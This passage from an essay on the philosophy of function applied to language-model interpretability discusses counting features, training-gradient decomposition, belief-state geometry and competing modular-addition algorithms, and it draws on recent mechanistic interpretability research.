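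Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained after pre-training, so some of its parts may not come from pre-training. Its ability to break lines probably does, since line breaking is common in pre-training text and even tiny pre-trained models can do it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small network as it learns the task. Early in training, removing the count has no effect, but its influence grows as the counting structure forms. On Cummins's account, the count acquires its role in placing line breaks only when the network begins to use it.

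### Could a sceptic choose next-token prediction as the task?

Causal-role functions depend on which capacity an investigator wants to explain, so a sceptic could choose next-token prediction and conclude that the parts' function is to predict tokens.

This argument repeats the fallacy of division. The line-break study analyses the capacity the sceptic has chosen, next-token prediction, because a line break is a token, as Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten. Yet the study's explanation of how the model places line breaks refers to counts, widths and comparisons.

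The sceptic could insist that each part, too, contributes by raising the probability of the right token. This analysis is possible, but it is like explaining the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of the heart and vessels. It also predicts very little. If we know only that the counting features help Claude predict tokens, we should expect some predictions to get worse without them, but we can't tell which. If the features count characters, we should expect removing them to worsen line breaks and little else, and lowering the count to keep "aluminum" on the same line. A sceptic who adds these details has accepted that the features count characters.

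Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for trying to settle what mechanisms a model contains by saying that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. Both statements are true of every language model, so they can't distinguish one that tracks an Othello board from one that doesn't.

The choice of task can still affect claims about what a model represents. Harding deliberately defines representation relative to a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes such claims less general. Analyzed task by task, the feature for 6 plus 9 would help to find a year in one case and a minute in another. But one description covers both, because the feature gives the last digit of a sum each time. The researchers found the feature using plain arithmetic and then found it active in references and tables, which is good evidence that the description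 doesn't depend on the task they started with.

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five language models, then tested whether a circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for grammatical tasks did better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks that required reasoning or knowledge. But even the grammatical circuits had few parts in common, so a model may not have a single part that handles grammar.

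### Miscounting and malfunction

Records of changes to code often contain the marker "@@", and a line's length may need to be counted from that marker instead of from the last line break. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the ordinary sentence about aluminum, some of the attention heads involved in counting attended to the marker as well as to the previous line break, and Claude no longer predicted the next break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, but several that are common in code disrupted the prediction much more.

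It is natural to say that Claude miscounted, and Harding's third criterion gives a basis for calling the count a mistake. Relative to the task of predicting line breaks, the count is a misrepresentation if correcting it would restore the right prediction. Cummins's account offers no obvious basis for calling it a mistake, just as it offered none in the case of the heart that can't pump.

Harding also distinguishes errors caused by a fault in the parts that produce a representation from errors caused by an unusual input. The "@@" case looks more like the second, since the same response would be useful in a record of code changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a small network that classifies pairs of items as matching or not. When part of the network treats two different items as the same, that error helps explain the network's wrong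 answer.

The third criterion seems worth keeping for questions about function, because without it a part that fails at its job is hard to tell from a part with a different job. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its own purposes, because testing for use already involves switching a representation from true to false. *Representation in large language models* also leaves it out.

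However, the investigator sets the standard by choosing which task to study. If someone were studying how well the model resists misleading text, the same miscount would be a failure of a different capacity, and different parts might be at fault. An etiological theorist could offer a standard that doesn't depend on the investigator, but would need to know which effect of the counting heads led training to preserve them.

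### When other parts compensate

When researchers ablate one part of a language model, later parts sometimes make up for the loss. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost. An ablation that barely changes the output is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part has no role.

Li and colleagues had a related problem with Othello-GPT. When they edited the model's representation of the board at only one layer, later layers could use unedited information to restore some of the original board, so they had to repeat the edit at each subsequent layer. In the Dallas example, too, Claude links Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas, so removing one route might leave the answer unchanged.

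When other parts of a model compensate for a missing part, researchers mostly miss what that part contributes, and are much less likely to see a contribution that isn't there. If other parts had only compensated for the loss of the Texas features, Claude should have kept answering "Austin". It answered "Sacramento" instead, so later parts must have used the California features that replaced them. Experiments that substitute one value for another are therefore more convincing than those that only remove something.

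Backup parts also make it less clear what counts as a function. A part that does nothing until another fails contributes nothing to the intact network's predictions, but it helps explain how the network withstands damage. On Cummins's account, it has a function relative to the network's capacity to withstand damage, but not relative to the intact network's capacity to predict.

### How much of a model do these studies explain?

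Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The substitute features don't reproduce Claude's activity exactly, and the graphs don't explain why each attention head attends where it does. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing what the heads attended to, so it didn't appear in the graphs.

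A method that fails on most prompts can't establish what the parts of a language model do in general. But a few well-tested exceptions are enough to refute the autocomplete argument's claim that predicting tokens is *all* that any of them do. The character count and the Othello board are probably the best exceptions, because researchers could change the model's internal count or board and get the output that their description predicted.

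We can't tell from these exceptions how common such parts are. Gurnee and colleagues suspect they found such clear structure partly because models do line breaking very well. For tasks a model does unreliably, researchers may find a patchwork of associations much closer to the stored table of sums.

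## Can the part of the training signal that produced a feature be identified?

Ablation and patching test what a part of a network contributes now, but an etiological theorist also wants to know why training kept it. This is hard to settle for organs, since nobody can rerun the evolution of the heart. But researchers can retrain a small network from the same starting weights, on the same texts in the same order, and measure how each step changes a chosen feature. They can also change one thing about the training run and see whether the feature still forms.

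The most puzzling features are those that don't help predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", a network may already have an active feature for Austin, although it can predict "is" without knowing the capital. If training rewards only next-token prediction, it is unclear where such a feature comes from.

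### Myopic training

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations for why what a network computes at one token is useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful for later tokens, even if it doesn't help with the next one. In what they call breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

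Pre-caching is possible because gradient descent adjusts a network's calculations at earlier tokens to reduce errors at later ones. When a network gives "Austin" too low a probability, gradient descent adjusts the calculations at "is", the token just before it, and also those at "Texas", because attention heads at "is" use their results. Wu and colleagues devised myopic training, which blocks the adjustment at "Texas". The heads can still use the earlier activations, but errors at later tokens no longer change how the network computes them. Myopic training doesn't favour pre-caching, so the difference in loss between a myopic network and a normal one (the "myopia gap") estimates how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

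Wu and colleagues first built a task suited to pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number $x$. Usually it has to repeat that number, but occasionally it has to add up $\sin(10x)$ for the ten previous numbers. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and add the stored sines later. Normally trained networks computed the sines in advance even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, which gave each sine less than a one in ten chance of being used. Their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

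The gap between normal and myopic training was much smaller on ordinary text. A network of GPT-2's design with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3.8% and 3.3% for the right token. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, or about 0.5%. Wu and colleagues favour breadcrumbs as the explanation for small models because most of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching.

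In tests on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more in larger models. But those models had already gone through normal pre-training before the myopic training began, so they may have kept some pre-cached features. If they did, the comparison understates the gap.

### Three parts of the gradient

The myopia gap describes a whole network, so it can't show where any one feature came from. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) presents a method for tracing the origin of single features. It calls a feature useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token doesn't need it. The Austin feature is useless at "Texas" but useful at "is".

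Their method splits the gradient into three parts. A network with one weight and two tokens is enough to illustrate the split. Suppose the network receives a number from each token, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and multiplies both by the same weight $w$ to get $f_1 = wa_1$ and $f_2 = wa_2$. The loss at the first token, $L_1$, depends on $f_1$. The loss at the second, $L_2$, depends on $f_2$ and also on $f_1$, which an attention head carries forward. By the chain rule, the slope of the total loss is

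$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial f_1}a_1}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial f_1}a_1}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial f_2}a_2}_{\text{shared}}$$

Each part is named for how it affects $f_1$, the feature at the first token. The direct part changes $w$ because $f_1$ affects the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached part changes it because $f_1$ affects the prediction after that. The shared part changes $w$ only because of $f_2$, but this also changes $f_1$ because the network uses the same weight at both tokens. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

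A real network has far too many paths to list, so they separate the parts by subtraction. Let $r$ be the activations at one layer and one position $i$, let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\bar{L}_j$ be the same loss with $r$ treated as a constant, so that no gradient passes through it. The difference between the gradients of $L_j$ and $\bar{L}_j$ is whatever does pass through $r$. Then

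$$\nabla L = \left(\nabla L_i - \nabla \bar{L}_i\right) + \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla \bar{L}_j\right) + \sum_{j}\nabla \bar{L}_j$$

From left to right, the terms are the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. The equation is exact because the last sum adds back everything the brackets subtract. Positions before $i$ need no bracket because they can't read $r$.

### Measuring influence

The next step is to measure how far each part of the gradient moves a feature towards the form it has when training ends. If $v$ is the feature's direction, its value on a given text is $v \cdot r$. Rofin and colleagues define the mismatch between the current weights $\theta$ and the final weights $\theta^*$ as

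$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v \cdot r_{\theta} - v \cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

The influence of a part $G$ of the gradient is the rate at which the mismatch would grow if the weights moved along $G$:

$$I_G = \left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}R(\theta + \varepsilon G)\right|_{\varepsilon = 0}$$

Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part of the gradient is bringing the feature closer to its final form.

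Suppose a feature has a value of 1 now and 2 in the finished network, so the mismatch is 0.5. One training step raises the value by 0.02 through the direct part, 0.05 through the pre-cached part and 0.03 through the shared part. This brings the value to 1.1 and the mismatch to 0.405. The method attributes reductions of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 to the three parts, a total of 0.10. The true reduction is 0.095, because influence uses the slope at the start of the step.

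Because a feature's direction isn't known until training is over, the researchers train the network once, find the directions with linear probes, and then train it again in exactly the same way while adding up the influences batch by batch.

This comes closer than an ablation to being evidence of an etiological function, because it identifies which errors pushed the weights towards the feature. But it doesn't by itself establish that the feature, once formed, reduced those errors, which a theorist like Millikan would also require.

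### Two toy tasks

In the first toy task, Majority, each text has ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten drawn from whichever were most common in the first half. The feature "most common token so far" is useless until the tenth token, because random tokens can't be predicted. In the second task, Conditioned Majority, the second half repeats whichever token most often came after "A". Here the researchers tracked the feature "the previous token is A", which is also useless in the first half.

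Rofin and colleagues used myopic training to block pre-caching, and gave the first ten positions their own weights to block circuit sharing. Probes were worst at recovering the two features from the random half when both were blocked, and allowing either one improved recovery.

Myopic networks also failed to learn Conditioned Majority properly, getting about 76% of first answers right, compared with 99% or more for the others. The task requires one layer to mark the tokens that follow "A" so that the next layer can count them, and those marks never help to predict a random token.

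In Majority, the influence on the feature was mostly shared during the random tokens, and this changed at the tenth, where the feature starts to help predict the next token. At the third token, then, the feature is largely a by-product of the network running the same weights that are useful at the tenth. Similarly, men have nipples because the genes that build them in women, where they feed infants, also act in men.

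### The Othello board again

A network that predicts Othello moves keeps track of the board, including discs that make no difference to the next move. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on 5.12 million random games to find out why. They counted a disc as useful at a given moment if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. The 95% confidence intervals for the total influence over training were:

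| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part clearly helped the network represent useful discs, but for useless discs the interval for its effect includes zero. The network still learned to represent useless discs through the other two parts. The pre-cached part contributed because a disc that doesn't matter now may matter in three moves. The shared part contributed because the weights that track a corner of the board when it matters keep tracking it when it doesn't. The shared part was probably larger.

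A feature that formed partly through the shared part isn't always a by-product. For a disc at move 20, the shared part includes everything the same weights do at other moves, whether they help with the next move there or with later ones, as well as gradients that have nothing to do with discs. A feature is a by-product at move 20 to the extent that it formed through the shared part and not through the other two. The useless discs are not purely by-products, because their pre-cached interval lies above zero.

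These results may also explain a disagreement about Othello networks. Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported that the internal board is fragile, especially where two different boards allow the same moves. Rofin and colleagues' probes likewise recovered useless discs less accurately than useful ones, though better than chance. But these measurements came from only one network and covered 16 central squares at every fourth move. The influences also varied considerably during a game.

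All three parts come from errors in predicting tokens, so a defender of the autocomplete view can still say that everything in the network exists because of token prediction, but not that each feature exists because it helped predict the *next* token.

### Children's stories

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on short children's stories written by GPT-4. The loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with normal training, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 3.7% and 8.0% for the right token. The gap in loss is six times the one Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2's design. The two studies used different networks, texts and lengths of training, so it is hard to say why the gaps differ.

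The myopic models did learn grammar. Probes for parts of speech and for grammatical relations, such as being the subject of a verb, worked about as well on them as on normal models. The direct influence on these features was also much larger than the pre-cached influence. This makes sense, since knowing that the current word is an adjective helps to predict a noun as the next word.

The exception was a feature that represents how far through the story a token is. The models trained on passages cut from random places in the stories, so they had to infer a token's place in the story from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-cached influence on this feature exceeded direct influence. Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching serves more complex properties of a text, which is plausible, but they tested only one such property.

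### From ablation to training history

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2, an open model from Google with about two billion weights, the researchers estimated influence from the finished model. They ablated a feature at token $i$ and measured $D_j$, the resulting change in the model's probabilities for token $j$. They then calculated

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}}$$

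If removing a feature changes the prediction of the next token by 0.1 and the later predictions by a total of 0.3, then $Q$ is 3. Rofin and colleagues argue that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, in three steps:

1. Both parts of the gradient reach the weights through the same activations. The factor that describes how the weights affect those activations therefore appears in both influences, and cancels in the ratio.
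2. What remains is how steeply the loss at the next token, or at later ones, rises when the feature changes.
3. An ablation measures this rise. If the model already predicts the text perfectly, the expected rise in loss at each token equals $D_j$.

The first step treats the common factor as a single number, but a change in the weights can move the activations further in some directions than in others, and then the factor doesn't cancel exactly. No real model satisfies the assumption in the third step either. $Q$ is therefore probably best taken as a rough guide.

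Even so, the approximation connects the two accounts of function. Ablation is standard evidence of a feature's causal role. If the approximation holds, ablation is also evidence of which errors would cause training to restore the feature if something disturbed it. But this applies only near the final model. If a feature formed as a by-product and became useful later, $Q$ would reflect only the later use. Godfrey-Smith thinks that only recent selection gives a part its function, so he could accept this limit more easily than a theorist interested in how the feature began.

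Among 14,565 features in one layer of Gemma 2, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. A feature for the article "An" had a value of 0.011, so it affected almost only the next token. The highest value belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in code, which constrain the lines that follow. Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes.

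### Looking ahead and planned rhymes

Researchers can often predict tokens several places ahead from a model's current activations. If this were mainly due to pre-caching, features with a high $Q$ should be the most useful for such predictions. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps from Gemma 2's activations to tokens up to five places further ahead, and measured how heavily each map relied on each feature. The correlation with $Q$ was negative at every distance, so features that mainly affect the next token tended to be more useful for predicting later ones. They consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

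This need not conflict with the experiment in which Claude selected "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it, because ordinary text seldom requires choosing a word so far in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that in ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, where the rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, probes at the line break did far better. So we can't infer much about rhymes from a finding about look-ahead in general.

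The evidence on rhymes in other models is mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it by changing activations at the end of the first line. When they pushed one model towards "-ight", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that implicit planning is universal.

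Ma and Rui's results give weaker evidence of planning. In the larger models they tested, probes could recover the rhyme at the line break, but replacing the activations there had a substantial effect only in Gemma 3 27B, where it changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, still relied on the last word of the first line. This doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, who also intervened on that word. But a model that goes back to "fright" when it needs a rhyme may just be using the word as a cue. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "improvisation" for cases where a model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

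Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test also requires a planned word to cause the model to write a context that suits it. In Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features often changed the final word, but the new lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old lines did.

On a simpler task, choosing between "a" and "an", the largest of these models did pass the test, while the two smallest always chose "a". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" is active in the largest model and makes it write "an" instead of "a". This feature represents a word two tokens away, but it also helps predict the very next token, so direct learning could have produced it. Rofin and colleagues therefore contrast breadcrumbs with planning too sharply, because a plan that helps predict the next token can also be a breadcrumb.

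Nobody has traced the training signal behind Claude's "rabbit" features. They might be pre-cached, or they might have formed because the planned rhyme already affects how the line begins. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason to expect little pre-caching in such cases. During pre-training, the text supplies the "an" before "accountant" whether or not the network would have produced it, so a network that failed to plan for "accountant" never has to continue from its own mistake.

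### Which texts, and when?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads, the parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, to particular training texts. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, these heads raise the probability of "B". The researchers estimated how much each text contributed to the heads, then retrained small Pythia models with the most influential texts (at most 10% of the total) either left out or repeated. The heads formed later when these texts were left out and sooner when they were repeated, while doing the same with random texts had almost no effect.

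Many of the most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files and strings of gibberish, which fits what induction heads do. But the heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without those texts, and they continued to develop when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts during the critical period. So the existence of a head may not depend on any small set of texts.

Researchers can also follow a feature through training by comparing saved copies of a network. Finding the same feature in two copies is difficult because separately trained dictionaries of features differ even when they describe similar networks (*Learning to Read Out*, 2026). Researchers therefore use crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for several copies. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features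 begin to form around a specific point in pre-training, and more complex ones later.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form at different stages of training. A Pythia model with a billion weights went from near chance to over 90% accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and then hardly improved. But the features it relied on kept changing, from detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" early on to detectors for grammatical classes such as prepositions later. A detector for the fragment "man" mattered after 1 billion tokens, hardly at all after 4 billion, and again after 286 billion. If only recent selection counts, such a feature could lose a function and regain it while the model's accuracy barely changed.

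*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that different attention heads contribute most to a circuit at different stages of its formation, although the relation they compute stays the same. An etiological theorist who assigns the function to a particular head would have to say that the function began when that head became a main contributor, but one who assigns it to the circuit could also count the earlier history.

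## What does the objective force a network to compute, and what does it leave open?

The Pythia model that learned verb forms came to rely on different features while its accuracy hardly changed. This could happen because the loss doesn't depend on how a network computes its probabilities. The loss is also measured only on the training text, so two networks with the same loss may assign different probabilities to other texts.

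The objective constrains a network's behaviour directly, but it constrains the mechanism only where the behaviour requires a certain kind of mechanism. For example, a network that correctly adds any two whole numbers below one hundred must use both numbers, because neither alone determines the sum. But it doesn't have to carry digits, since a stored table of sums would give the same answers.

### Pasts that imply different futures

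Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on chaotic systems, gives a more general answer to what a predictor needs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a source of digits that repeats three steps: it produces a 0, then a 1, then either digit at random. For example, it might produce 011010011. Someone who starts reading in the middle has to work out from the digits which step comes next.

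Before the first digit, all three steps are equally likely. Suppose the first digit is 0. The chance of a fixed 0 was 1/3 and the chance of a random 0 was 1/6, so the digit is twice as likely to be the fixed one. The probabilities for the next step then change as follows:

| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
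| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities for the next step make up a belief state. For any source with hidden states like these, let $\eta$ be the current belief state and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ the probability that the source, when in state $i$, produces the token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After $x$, the new belief state is

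$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After 01 and after 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a predictor could treat these pasts alike if it had to predict only one more digit. But if that digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100). A predictor that had stored only the next-digit probabilities couldn't tell these cases apart. Since they are equally common, it could do no better than give each digit a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 where zero was possible.

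*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves the general result. Grouping two pasts together exactly when they give the same probabilities to every possible future produces the smallest representation that still predicts accurately. *What Is a Macrostate?* explains that any other grouping that predicts as well divides these groups further, apart from pasts that have no chance of occurring.

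A perfect next-token predictor that carries a summary of the past from one token to the next has to keep information about the whole future, including information that makes no difference to the next token. This is surprising on the autocomplete view.

Language models don't quite fit this description, however, because nearly all of them are transformers, networks whose attention heads can look back at earlier tokens. At the end of 010, a transformer could recompute everything from the three digits, so it wouldn't need to have distinguished 01 from 10 one step earlier. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication is much less obvious for transformers than for networks that carry a summary forward, and they treat it as a hypothesis to test.

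### Belief states in trained networks

For their first test, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state for this source is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal predictor would visit form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations at the last layer to the correct belief states, and the same fractal appeared, having formed gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts before fitting the map, it sent everything to the middle of the triangle.

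A network that represented only next-token probabilities would also have passed the test that revealed the fractal, because this source's next-token probabilities determine its belief states. A second source produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-digit probabilities, so the two can be tested separately. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (0.31). The network kept distinctions that the next token didn't require, though the researchers could recover them only by combining the activations of all its layers.

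These experiments decoded belief states but didn't test whether the network used them, and the sources had at most five hidden states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, went further on both points. They gave six open language models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial sources. They designed 30 of the sources themselves, so those 30 were probably not in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99.

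Balcells and colleagues then replaced a model's belief state with one from a different sequence. The model's predictions shifted to those that the new belief state implied, and were about as accurate for it as an unaltered model's would have been. Inserting a random belief state didn't produce this shift, so the models use something in that part of their activity. But changing a belief state usually also changes the next-token probabilities, and they leave open whether the information beyond those probabilities affects any later prediction. They also chose sources that the models predicted well.

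Other researchers have extended the theory to more complicated sources. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) covers sources made up of several parts, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) covers agents whose actions affect what they observe.

### How much depends on optimality?

The theorem describes a perfect predictor, and no language model is one. The web probably contains lists of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. A perfect predictor of those pages would have to factor the numbers. An actual network has a high loss on those tokens, and training continues on other text. The objective favours factoring, but it can't make a network do something it has no practical way to learn.

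The models in Balcells and colleagues' study were also far from perfect predictors. For a typical source, the largest Qwen model predicted about as well as a simple rule that uses only the last three to five letters. The probes recovered more information about the source than the model's predictions reflected.

For ordinary language, an exact belief state would need far more dimensions than a network's activations have. Shai and colleagues conclude that a network would have to compress it, but the theorem doesn't determine which distinctions the network keeps. The objective gives some guidance, since dropping a distinction that often matters for prediction raises the training loss more than dropping one that rarely does. But Rofin and colleagues point to artificial tasks on which networks trained on next-token prediction learned only what helped with the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction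 Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second objective, predicting the network's own next internal state, to encourage transformers to learn belief states, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce compact ones.

Networks that predict perfectly can store their information in different ways. Rick Goldstein, whose work Shai and colleagues cite, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-digit task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The linear pattern in trained networks therefore reflects what gradient descent tends to find in transformers and doesn't follow from the objective.

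### Two ways to add on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues' small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of a clock's 12. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy can use different algorithms.

In the Clock, the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, a network adds two numbers as angles on a circle. In the Pizza, it takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice containing that point. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on the line from 2 to 8.

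The Pizza works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, but so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, which has a different sum. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer $c$ to $a + b$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

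With 12 numbers, $w$ is 30 degrees, and the correct answer, 4, gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

Because of this difference, the researchers could identify the algorithm by checking whether a network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The Pizza network made up for its weakness by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer on another. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle, 91.4% with three, and 100% with all six.

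The training data didn't determine which algorithm formed. The researchers varied how much attention could depend on the input, from normal attention to a fixed pattern. Networks with nearly normal attention mostly learned the Clock, while those with nearly fixed attention mostly learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed attention to depend more on the input before they mostly learned the Clock. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers on circles.

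Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the contrast between Clock and Pizza networks. They downloaded the original networks, grouped the units that worked together, and found that the activity in both formed nearly the same flat disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. They conclude that both designs learn one algorithm and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise argues that both kinds of network approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

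The evidence for two quite different algorithms now looks much weaker. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together, and their activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened torus, and so a variation on the same solution. That seems reasonable for an abstract description of the algorithm, but the two designs still differ internally, and both can learn the task.

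### When do two networks work the same way?

The dispute about the Clock and the Pizza is hard to settle without a standard for when two mechanisms are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose one in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Two explanations of how a network does a task are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this standard, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network is more similar to its own variants than to the other network. A score near 1 means the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks.

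They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 networks for each of six algorithms, all at least 96% accurate. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged only 0.01. The method therefore distinguishes large differences from small ones, which a yes-or-no standard would not.

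Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end in "Mary". Scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and scores between them averaged 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had also found different circuits in the two families. All these models were trained on the same objective and do the same task, so this is better evidence than modular addition that real language models can compute the same prediction in different ways.

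The method measures only linear similarity, and for these models it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found. Sun and Toneva also can't explain why two Pythia models scored unusually high against particular GPT-2 models.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict very well without representing the law that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

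They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program to find the formula that best described its outputs, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

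Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of one law. However, their method measures what a network learns easily from new examples, which is only indirect evidence of how it predicted orbits. Predicting these orbits also didn't require computing forces. The simulated planets didn't affect one another, so each moved in an ellipse, and a network could predict its path by fitting an ellipse to its earlier positions.

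Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that transformers can learn either to fit the ellipse of a planet's orbit or to calculate the force on the planet. They trained networks on similar orbits but varied how many earlier positions each network could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$ about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). With two positions, they recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to calculate the planet's speed and direction, which Newton's law requires, but too few to fit an ellipse directly.

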